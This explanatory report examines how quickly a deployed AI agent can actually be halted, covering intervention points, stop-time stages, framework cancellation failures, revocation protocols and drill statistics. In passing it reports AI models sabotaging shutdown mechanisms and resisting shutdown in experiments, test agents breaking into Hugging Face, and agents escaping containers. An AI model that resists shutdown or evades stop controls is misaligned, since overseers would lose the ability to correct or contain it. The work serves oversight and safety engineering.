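# How Fast a Deployed AI System Can Be Halted in Practice

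## What is being halted, and who can halt it?

A deployed AI system does work for real users, such as answering their questions, writing and running software, or buying and booking things on their behalf. Halting it means ending all its new effects in the world, whether or not its processes still run on some machine. The stop time is the time from the first unwanted action to the last effect, and it is comparable to a train's braking distance. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) observes that physics fixes how long a train needs to stop and no rule can shorten it, but a regulator who knows the figure can set a speed limit to match.

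The subject became pressing in the summer of 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw two of its most capable models from everyone. In July, the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. By September, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026).

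### What a deployment consists of

The core of a deployed AI system is the model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough specialised processors can run it. A provider with many customers runs many identical copies at once on many servers, which often belong to several companies. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. The developer may then not control where the model runs or whether its operator can shut it down, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) points out.

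By itself, a model only turns input into output. If a user asks it to send an email, Perez explains, the model outputs a request, and the message is sent only when a program with access to the email account acts on that request. An agent consists of the model, the program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its requests, the tools that program can use (such as a browser, a database or a payment service), and the credentials that give it access to those tools. A credential is a password, digital key or certificate that lets a program use an account or service. "The program" is usually several programs, one to call the model and others to connect it to each tool.

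*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued thirty widely used agents. To qualify, an agent had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools, and write to a computer as well as read from it. Write access makes halting hard, because a changed record or a placed order remains after the agent stops. Nearly all thirty agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so the firm that sells an agent is often not the firm that runs the model inside it.

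A main agent may also start sub-agents to do parts of its job, each with its own session and perhaps its own server. It may schedule jobs that a computer will run later, whether or not any model is active then.

### Willingness to stop and speed of stopping

Much of the research on stopping AI concerns whether a system would let people stop it. Researchers call this property of the agent corrigibility, and the evidence on it is mixed. Perez reviews one set of experiments in which some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He also reports a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest rates for the kinds of misbehaviour tested.

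How long it takes to halt a deployed AI system depends on how many copies are running, which credentials they hold, how far their requests have already travelled, and who is on duty to give the order.

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested whether text planted on a web page could make a misbehaving agent stop. Such a signal can fail at delivery, when the agent never reads it, or at compliance, when the agent reads it and carries on. The researchers held delivery fixed by planting the text in the second page of every run, so they measured only compliance. This is a sensible way to study an agent, but it leaves out the work of getting an order to every copy that needs it, which can take up most of the time needed to halt a large deployment.

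Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to buy stock. At 2 p.m. a manager sees it ordering the wrong goods and tells it to stop, and the model does so at once. But its program has already put forty orders into a queue that the supplier will work through over the next twenty minutes. These are in-flight actions, which were accepted before the instruction to stop and can still take effect after it. Two sub-agents on another server never receive the message and go on ordering until someone finds them at 2:45. The system's last action comes at 6 p.m., four hours after the model stopped, when a scheduled job pays the day's invoices without calling the model.

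If a model would resist being halted if it could, but runs on one machine in a known location, "you literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

The two properties are connected when a stop relies on the agent's cooperation or the agent can reach the controls, because an unwilling agent then takes longer to halt. Perez would therefore keep the controls out of its reach. The program around the model is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. Halting takes longer if the agent has obtained other credentials or restarted elsewhere, because somebody has to find those credentials or the new instance first.

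An agent that obeys stop orders too readily also causes problems. In one case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges at the request of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop orders therefore need authentication, which adds a step before the halt.

### Where a stop can take effect

A kill switch is a mechanism prepared in advance to stop a system quickly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the idea to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process once hazardous conditions appear. Lee and colleagues add that in industry the ability to halt a process lies outside the process itself. The two sources' definitions use the words "rapidly" and "immediately"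 without specifying a time.

The CSET account describes a set of intervention levels rather than a single switch. They run from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the switch there. The owner need not be the company that developed the AI. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

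Each level has one or more enforcement points, which are the places where a stop order takes effect, such as a model server, a tool gateway or a bank's interface. Some levels may have many thousands, and the stop is complete only when the order has reached all of them.

The eight places listed here cover most of the points where a deployed AI system can be halted. The entries on who controls the tool gateway, the model service, the chip and the data centre draw on Perez, who maps six sites of his own.

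| Where the stop applies | Who usually controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | The firm that runs the agent, or the model provider | Little beyond that step of the task |
| A session | The same firms, and often the user | All unfinished work in the session |
| An account | The customer's administrator, or the model provider | Every other agent and employee on the account |
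| A tool gateway | The firm that deploys the agent | Other agents and programs that use the gateway |
| The model service | The model provider, with any cloud company that hosts copies | Every product built on the model |
| The network | The deploying firm, a cloud operator or an internet provider | Other traffic at the blocked addresses |
| The chip | The data-centre operator; under some proposals, the chip maker or a regulator | Other work on the same processors |
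| The data centre | Its operator, or the electricity utility | Every customer in the building |

Companies already sell tools for narrow stops. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Narrow stops leave other work running, but the operator has to know which session is at fault. When nobody knows, closing the account is quicker than searching, but it also stops every agent there that was working properly. If the model provider closes the account, the customer's program loses only its access to the model, so it can still carry out requests the model has already made.

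A tool gateway is a checkpoint through which an agent's requests pass on their way to other services. A stop there can catch requests that have left the model but not yet passed the gateway, which a stop at the model cannot do. Perez notes that a program that loses one tool may retry, pick another tool or send the task through a different channel, so a stop at the gateway is reliable only if the agent has no other route. Revoking the agent's credentials closes the other routes too, provided somebody has a complete list of them.

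Most people picture a halt at the model service, where the provider stops its servers from answering. Because so many agents depend on three model families, this would also disable products whose makers have no connection with the incident. Similarly, the June withdrawal affected everyone, even though the order covered only foreign nationals, because Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. The agents' own programs keep running on other firms' servers and retain their last instructions.

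Network stops vary widely in breadth, and the examples Feldgoise and colleagues give range from temporarily blocking a single address to breaking the connections between many. An agent behind the block may keep running without being able to reach anything new, which helps investigators by leaving it intact. Outside services still carry out work they accepted before the block.

Most of the ideas for control at the chip are still proposals. One is a lease, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip might need a message each minute to keep working. The interval between messages would set the longest time a chip could run after they stopped, here about a minute. A fault in the messaging would stop healthy chips just as quickly. Axios traces a similar "operating license"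 for chips to a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches alongside limits on interconnect, the links that let many chips work as one machine. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed covers control at the chip. Export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, but not how the chips run afterwards.

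Cutting the power to a data centre may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. It is also not necessarily quick. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

### Who holds the controls

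No firm appears in every row of the table. Perez concludes that the developer, the deploying firm and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what each could do. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

Perez also examined what was missing in past cases, using 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm that two language models had classified independently. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 632 incidents, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. For agentic systems, it was usually the technical means instead. This difference is only suggestive, because just 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems and Perez rates the coding of autonomy among the least reliable in the data. It does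 fit the anatomy, though, since someone with full legal authority to stop an agent may still control only one of the switches.

The switches needed depend on the incident. Against a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering the customer's address or restricting access to the model's API. Stopping an agent that has escaped its container without the deployer's knowledge may take several broad measures at once, which their owners must coordinate. In either case, someone must work out where the problem is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Finding these answers takes time if nobody has written them down beforehand. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in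 a kill switch system".

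## When has an AI system actually stopped?

How long a halt takes depends on which event counts as the end. The halt in the wholesaler's case could accurately be logged as taking a few seconds if it ended when the model obeyed, forty-five minutes if it ended with the sub-agents' last order, or four hours if it ended with the scheduled payment.

### Five places to stop the clock

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what each of three events leaves unresolved: a cancellation reply, a process exit and a revoked credential. The table adds the earliest point, when the stop order is sent, and the latest, when all of the system's effects have ended.

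| The clock stops when | What is then certain | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sends the order | Somebody tried to stop the system | Anything, if the order goes astray |
| The system acknowledges the order | One endpoint accepted the request or tried to act on it | Sub-agents, queued messages and half-finished operations can still take effect |
| The process exits | One program on one machine has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other copies carry on |
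| The issuer revokes the credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Credentials derived from it, cached approvals and work already accepted may remain good |
| No further effect can occur | The system can change nothing more | Nothing new, though earlier effects remain |

A sent stop order is easy to record but is weak evidence that the system stopped. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) separates seven facts that people tend to conflate: someone decides to stop the agent, the issuer emits an instruction, the instruction leaves the issuer's systems, a particular enforcement point is listed as a required recipient, that point receives the instruction, it applies or refuses the instruction, and an observer sees the intended change. None of these facts establishes the next. For example, if a message broker returns "queued",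 the sender knows only that the message reached the broker. The document is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is still a work in progress.

Many agent systems treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement may not mean that the task has stopped. *Airlock*, a November 2026 paper on containing groups of agents, compares the stop controls that agent software offers. Under A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, the receiving side attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed" (*Airlock*, 2026). A2A also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. CrewAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents, has no stop or cancel command, only limits on running time and number of steps.

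Zhu and Wang defend the cautious wording of cancellation protocols. A remote service may already have done something irreversible when the cancellation request arrives, so the protocols shouldn't promise that cancelling will prevent it. It is a mistake to read the reply to that request as proof that the work has ended.

Revoking a credential works wherever the agent is running, but a service that has already accepted a job may never check the credential again, and some services keep accepting a revoked credential for a while.

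### What agent software does after a stop

Developers often build agents on a framework, which is ready-made software with its own controls for pausing or cancelling a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls do what their names imply in six frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

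Khan counted an effect at its commit point, past which the tool cannot take the action back by itself. For an email, that is the moment the tool hands it over for delivery. Most of the tests involved no AI model. Each was a tiny scripted program with one control and a log showing when the effect occurred, so any failure came from the framework. Four kinds turned up:

- While a run waits for a person to approve an action, another action from the same step goes ahead. All five frameworks that can pause before an action allowed this.
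- After the person approves, the framework repeats the step from its beginning and performs an earlier action twice. Both versions of LangGraph did so.
- After someone cancels a run, a tool already at work finishes and its effect lands. All six frameworks allowed this in at least one configuration.
- After a time limit expires, the effect lands anyway. Four frameworks allowed this.

The failures after cancellation matter most for timing a halt. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on its own thread kept going after the caller had seen the run marked as cancelled. In three of them, Khan also tried a version of the tool that the framework could interrupt, and it stopped cleanly. An operator pressing "cancel" cannot see which version is running. The result also depended on how the job was written in Temporal, an engine that lets long jobs survive crashes. A job that regularly reported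 back to the engine received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical job that never reported back completed its action.

Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the approval failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead while the run was supposedly waiting for a person. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. The differences came entirely from how the models planned. Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with another call in the same turn, the action went ahead. A faster human response would not have helped, because the framework carried out the action before anyone could reject it.

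The 215 runs tested approval pauses rather than cancellations, and Khan picked the tasks to provoke the fault, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often an emergency stop fails. Ordinary episodes rarely trigger the fault. On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that other researchers wrote, two models produced 71 batches of calls containing an action that needed approval, and none of those batches also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time.

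That habit depends on the task, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying code and notifying the team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. Of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, 45 need at least two actions that change something. Khan also collected thirteen public bug reports of stop controls failing, but no user in them described an action going ahead during an approval pause. The fault is real but probably uncommon. No framework prevents it, so its frequency could change with the next model.

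Khan's fix is a small separate program called SoundGate, which must approve every tool action before it happens. The gate keeps a list of cancelled runs and rejects any request from them, however late it comes. A tool left over from a cancelled run may still finish computing, but the gate blocks its effect. With the gate in place, the same 1,200 runs leaked no effects. In twenty τ-bench episodes, it let through all twenty legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted over half a minute. Twenty episodes are too few to show that the gate never blocks a legitimate write, but enough to rule out delay as a serious objection.

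Like any tool gateway, SoundGate does not cover a tool that a developer forgot to connect, unless the operating system blocks every other route out. Khan also built and tested a setup with this blocking. SoundGate also cannot recall an action it has already released, such as an approved payment waiting for the bank's response.

People can also undo a stop by accident. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which an approval request stays on the screen after the user presses Stop, and a late click on "Allow" runs the step. Its specification therefore requires a stop to withdraw every open request, prevent new tool calls and halt the agent's helpers. The developers tested all three requirements in their own software. One stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, a failure that a single run would probably have missed, and they never found the cause.

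### A message that outlives its sender

A gate works for tools that one firm controls, but agents also hand work to other firms' systems, where it can continue after everything the operator can see has stopped. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a success reply, revokes the agent's token and watches its process exit. These signals are all accurate, but the queue still holds the message, and a worker program elsewhere can pick it up and act on the reservation.

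Deleting the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop the jobs that the worker does under a second, unrelated authorisation. Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether the permission that the operator withdrew can still cause a new effect, which is a narrower question than whether everything is idle. When it cannot, they call the result root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, from which the permissions of the agent and its sub-agents derive, and quiescence means that nothing more can happen under that grant.

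The protocol first permanently records that the grant has ended, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then adds a fence, a check that refuses any action still relying on the old grant. The fences take effect slightly later than the record, so some actions get through in between, and the services must produce a receipt for each one.

The services must also match each message sent between them with a record that it was accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise, a message could be missed if one service accurately reports an empty outbox just before sending it and another accurately reports an empty inbox just before receiving it. Work that has a separate valid authorisation can continue once the protocol has formally moved it to that authorisation.

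The protocol ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent", or stopped, means that every listed service has its fence and that all earlier actions and messages are accounted for. "Not quiescent" means that someone has found a task, message or permission that is still live. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate". Waiting longer does not change that verdict, and a provider's silence after a time-out is never evidence of a stop.

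Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases covering late effects, crashes, missing fences and other problems. In five cases, a program had scheduled an action before the attempt to stop it. In the two that used cancellation alone, the action went through after the cancellation had been acknowledged. The action also went through when the grant was ended without a fence. It failed in both cases with a fence. In two further cases, the fence still worked after a restart and against a process using outdated records.

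All 17 test cases produced the expected results. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The tests ran on a local system with dummy actions, so they support the protocol's logic but do not show how real providers would behave.

Many real providers may be unable to support Zhu and Wang's protocol. If a service offers no way to query its state, block an action or guarantee an expiry time, the protocol can return only "indeterminate". Closer observation from outside would not help, because two services can look identical when only one still has a pending action.

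The protocol's other limit is that it does not reverse effects already committed. It treats later delivery or settlement as part of the original commitment, so it can return a verdict of "quiescent" while a supplier is still filling orders it accepted before the fence was in place.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

The fastest way to end an agent's actions can leave its work in a dangerous state. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new server and somebody kills its process halfway. Each server now holds only part of the data, and neither is safe to use.

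Factory engineers have rules for the equivalent problem. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers the electrical equipment of machines in *Safety of machinery* (2016), its standard IEC 60204-1, which distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. A robot arm then brakes every joint as hard as it can and may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*.
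- Category 1 keeps the power on while the controller brings the machine to a standstill, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a standstill and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, according to *Emergency stop considerations* by the motor maker JVL. Category 2 is for changing operating modes, and wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger. The same page says a category 1 stop aims for a "safe state", in which the machine can lose power without causing harm. A machine may keep moving for a while after it loses power, and Schneider Electric warns operators to stay out of the area until it has coasted to a stop.

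The categories apply fairly well to agents. Killing the process is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the operator would let the agent finish or reverse its current step, then revoke its credentials. Pausing an agent but leaving its credentials in place corresponds to a category 2 stop, which is fine for maintenance but a poor choice when the agent itself is the danger. A controlled stop takes longer and depends on the software working properly while it shuts down. If an agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, killing it immediately is probably less harmful, even if that leaves a database half-moved.

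A car that stops in traffic may not be safe. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the roads of Wuhan, Reuters (2026) reported. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. Police said nobody was hurt, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated section of a ring road. A fault stopped these cars, but a deliberate order for every car to stop where it was would leave passengers in much the same position.

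Waymo's fleet had a related problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. In a statement quoted in a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), Waymo said that so many cars asked at once that replies came late. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, according to Fortune (2025). The Stanford commentary adds that stopped robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

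Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots "in waves", Smart Cities Dive reported. This was close to a category 1 stop. It needed working software in the cars and a working connection to them, and an operator cannot count on either in an emergency.

### A working definition

An AI system has halted when it can no longer start an action that reaches the outside world, and no action it started earlier can still take effect. The halt occurs at the moment of the last effect. An effect occurs when an outside service carries out the action, for example by booking an order or charging a card. The delivery of goods a week later is a consequence of that effect and does not count as a separate one.

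Under this definition, a system counts as stopped later than it does under Zhu and Wang's protocol. Their protocol could declare the system "quiescent" when a supplier has accepted forty orders but not yet processed them. The wholesaler would still have forty unwanted purchases coming, so the measured halt time should keep increasing, whether or not the model is still computing.

The record should have a separate entry for whether the halt left things in a safe state. If the definition of a halt included safety, two investigators could agree on every timestamp and still disagree about when the system halted.

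To show that a system has stopped, the operator first lists every enforcement point the order must reach, before any replies come in. Abak requires the list to come first because one compiled from the replies would omit the servers that never answered. For each point, the operator needs a record that the order arrived and another that it took effect, since confirmation from one server doesn't show that another has stopped. The operator also needs the outcome of every action accepted before the order.

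To confirm a halt, an observer independent of the agent's own software should watch for further effects over a stated period. The observer's report should be specific enough for others to check, such as "No purchases from this account between 6 p.m. and midnight" rather than "the agent is inactive." The clocks used must agree, or nobody can tell whether an action came before or after the order to halt. Collecting this evidence may take hours after the last effect, and that time should be reported separately because it is not part of the halt.

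Where a provider cannot answer, the record should read "cannot be determined", with the provider's name beside it. An enforcement point that nobody thought to list is a harder problem. Abak would have operators state whether anyone has verified that the list is complete or only declared it so. At 2:50 p.m. the wholesaler's manager could have confirmed that the model was idle, the supplier's queue was empty and both sub-agents were off. If the scheduler was not on the list, the manager would have recorded a complete halt three hours and ten minutes before the system paid the invoices.

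## How is stop time divided up and measured?

With the last effect as the end of a halt, the time before it divides into four stages:

stop time = detection time + decision time + propagation time + drain time

Each stage starts at the event that ends the previous one, so no time between stages goes uncounted. The timestamps are usually in logs that belong to different firms.

| Stage | Starts with | Ends with | Log that shows the end |
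|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first unwanted action | An alert that reaches a person or program able to act | The paging or alerting system |
| Decision | That alert | The order to stop | The audit log of the stop control, or the incident ticket |
| Propagation | The order | Enforcement at the last enforcement point | Model servers, tool gateways and credential issuers |
| Drain | The last enforcement | The last effect of an action already under way | The bank, supplier or other outside service |

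The time of the first unwanted action is the hardest to establish, because nobody recognises the action when it happens. Investigators find it afterwards in the records of a tool or an outside service. If they later discover an earlier unwanted action, the measured stop time increases.

The other boundaries need rules too. Detection does not end when an alert reaches a mailbox that nobody reads. If an automatic rule raises an alert and orders the stop at the same instant, decision time is almost zero. When the switches have different owners, one incident may need several orders, and Perez found no legal instrument that provides for a halt at several sites at once. In that case, decision time ends with the first order to stop the system, and the calls to the other owners count as propagation. Propagation also includes the time spent finding a copy that the order missed.

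Drain time is easy to miss when a tool keeps working after its run has been reported as cancelled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes three trials in which the developers interrupted their agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end every time. Timing the stop from that message would have given a figure near zero instead of about 30 seconds.

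Propagation and drain together make up the order-to-halt time. A drill measures this part most directly, since everyone knows when the order went out.

Verification time, which follows the last effect, stays out of the sum. Including it would make the most careful operator look the slowest.

### Timing a stop in pieces

A whole stop, from first bad action to last effect, is hard to test, so operators will mostly time the stages separately and add them up. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. A reactor's safety analysis uses the total time from when a sensor reading crosses its limit until the control rods are fully inserted, according to *Revise Response Time Testing Definition* (2017), a proposal from the industry task force TSTF. Plants generally test the sensor, the electronics and the final device separately because each needs its own procedure.

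The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, allows response time to be measured in "any series of sequential, overlapping, or total steps" that covers all of it, according to its standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors. A gap between tests hides any delay that falls within it, while an overlap only counts some time twice. Suppose one test of an AI system ends when a gateway receives the stop order, and the next begins when the gateway applies it. If the order waits five minutes in the gateway's queue, neither test will include those five minutes.

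Under the NRC definition, a reactor's trip response time ends when the coils that hold up the control rods lose their voltage. The rods still have to fall after that, so the safety analysis uses a later end point. Propagation and drain in an AI system are separated in the same way.

Plants may also use an allocated response time for some components instead of a measured one. The TSTF proposal cites a database of more than 4,200 response-time measurements on pressure sensors, which contained no response-time failures. AI operators have no comparable record for a bank's queue or a cloud firm's permission cache. If part of a stop time comes from a supplier's specification, the operator should say so.

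The 95th percentile is the time within which 19 in 20 stops finish. Adding the 95th percentiles of the four stages does not give the 95th percentile of the total, although average stage times do add up to the average total.

### How incident teams count time

Cloud companies already time their responses to outages. Martin Check, a reliability manager at Microsoft Azure, describes Azure's measures in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* (SRE is site reliability engineering). Time to detect runs from the first impact a customer could see until an operator can see the incident. Time to engage runs from then until the right engineer is working on it, and time to fix runs until that engineer has mitigated the problem. The three add up to time to mitigate.

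Time to detect closely matches detection time. Time to engage covers the early part of decision time, and time to fix covers the rest of it, plus propagation and perhaps some drain. Many teams also track time to acknowledge, which runs from the alert until somebody responds to it. Rootly, which sells incident software, warns that engineers who have a target for this will acknowledge alerts quickly without necessarily dealing with them. For a halt, acknowledgement is a useful timestamp within decision time, which continues until somebody gives the order.

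Outage response also has a different goal from a halt, since it aims to get the service working again rather than to stop it. Outage records are therefore of little use for studying propagation or drain in a halt, but they are useful for studying detection and how the right person is reached.

On detection, the evidence for AI services is discouraging, though dated. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. This matters because Azure's time to detect was ten times longer when customers found the outage first, as the O'Reilly chapter reports. The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate,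 at 1.12 units of time on average against 0.65. (Microsoft does not publish the real durations.)

Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitors have probably improved since. But most of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined were failed deployments or slow or unavailable services, which monitors are built to detect. In 14.5% of the incidents, the service ran normally but produced bad output. These incidents most closely resemble a misbehaving agent, and it was often users who noticed them.

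### What an average hides

The usual summary of such records is the mean time to recovery, or MTTR, though it is not always a mean. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* defines the software company's MTTR as the median over the past 30 days. Recovery time is measured from the start of customer impact, or from the incident's declaration if nobody has entered the start time. In the latter case, the figure leaves out everything before the declaration.

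A true mean has a different problem because incident durations are skewed, with many short incidents and a few very long ones. InfoQ reported that 53% of incidents in the VOID, a collection of public incident reports, ended within two hours.

Long outages matter more than one would expect from their number. *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) describes a hypothetical service whose median outage lasts 30 minutes, while one outage in a hundred lasts ten hours. The mean outage lasts just over an hour, but the outage a customer runs into lasts about six hours on average, because a long outage catches more customers than a short one. The customer's remaining wait, counted from when they arrive, averages about three hours.

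If halts followed the same curve, the longest tenth or so, those over two hours and 38 minutes, would account for half of all the time that systems spent running after their first bad action. If an agent did harm at a steady rate, half of the harm would happen during those halts. An operator could lower the median every quarter without making these long halts any shorter.

In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulated incidents to test whether mean recovery times could show real improvement, and found them "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) thinks it would be a mistake to abandon such measures, and uses simulation to work out how many incidents are needed to detect a change. Both positions can hold for a company with thousands of incidents. Serious AI halts are much rarer, and de Vesine and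 Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that naive metrics are especially harmful when events are infrequent, so a firm that has had only four halts should publish how long each one took.

Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests a quick test, which is to check in a year of records whether most of the lost time came from many short incidents or a few long ones. If a few long incidents account for most of it, durations may follow a power law, under which extreme values are common enough that a sample's average can be far from the true average. The test cannot identify the exact distribution, because the imaginary service above would give the same result without following a power law, but it does show when to examine the longest incidents individually.

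### The slowest enforcement point

Within a single halt, the average is even less useful, because propagation ends only when the last enforcement point has acted.

Suppose an order goes out to N points at once, and each takes a random time with mean m to enforce it, independently of the rest. Suppose also that the delays are exponential, meaning that a point which has not yet stopped is just as likely to stop in the next second however long it has already taken. On average, the first point stops after m/N. There are then N − 1 left, and the next stops after a further m/(N − 1). This continues until one point remains, which takes a further m by itself. The expected total is

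m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ m(ln N + 0.577)

With 10,000 points and a mean delay of 2 seconds, this gives a full stop time of about 20 seconds. Half the points have stopped after 1.4 seconds and 99% after about 9. Stopping the last ten points takes roughly six of the 20 seconds. One full stop in twenty would take more than 24 seconds.

These stop times are good, and multiplying the fleet by ten adds less than five seconds, so size alone does not make a deployment slow to halt. Problems arise when the assumptions behind these times fail.

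Suppose one of the 10,000 copies is missing from the list and runs for 45 minutes before somebody finds it. Propagation then takes 45 minutes instead of 20 seconds, but the mean delay across all copies rises only from 2 seconds to 2.27, so the change would be hard to notice on a dashboard that shows the average.

A stop order sent to 10,000 points can miss at least one even when each point is very reliable. If each point has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of missing the order, the chance that at least one misses it is 63%. To have a 99% chance of reaching all of them, the operator needs a failure rate of about one in a million per point.

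The formula also fails when points share a source of failure. Suppose all 10,000 points receive their orders through one relay, which is down for ten minutes on one occasion in a hundred. The expected propagation time rises only from about 20 seconds to 26, but one halt in a hundred takes over ten minutes. Correlation can also help, since points that all wait for the same message and then act together stop at the same time. The danger is a shared part whose failure delays every order sent through it, including retries.

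TSTF's *Control Rod Scram Time Testing* reproduces a rule for boiling-water reactors that limits how many control rods may be slow and, to prevent clusters, allows no more than two slow rods side by side. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the limit was 13 slow rods out of 185, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS 2010). In a January 2010 test, 21 rods were slow. Workers had not been tracking results for individual rods, as other plants commonly do, and they saw clear warning signs when they reviewed the earlier results. Similarly, an AI operator who records only the total time for each drill would miss a server that gets slower every month.

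However, an AI operator cannot use the same quota. A reactor can shut down with a few rods late because the others absorb enough neutrons, but one overlooked copy of an agent with working credentials can keep placing orders after 9,999 others have stopped. The NRC has a more useful rule for calculating how securely a reactor is shut down. The calculation must assume that the most effective rod is stuck fully out, unless two independent checks confirm that every rod is in. An AI operator could similarly assume that the copy with the widest access never receives the stop command, and check that another measure, such as revoking its credentials, would still contain it.

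### How little a few drills prove

Suppose a firm has run ten stop drills and all ten succeeded. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. For ten drills, the approximation gives 30% and the exact answer is 26%, so ten perfect drills cannot rule out a switch that fails one time in four. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure.

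A firm also needs many drills to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile of its stop times. Each drill has a 95% chance of finishing within the true 95th percentile. If the drills are independent, there is a 60% chance that ten of them all do, so that even the slowest result is too low an estimate. That chance falls below 5% only at 59 drills (0.95^59 is about 0.048), when the firm can say with 95% confidence that the slowest drill took at least as long as the 95th percentile. Running 59 drills would take almost 15 years at one a quarter. At one a week it would take nearly 14 months, during which the firm would probably have changed both the model and the software around it.

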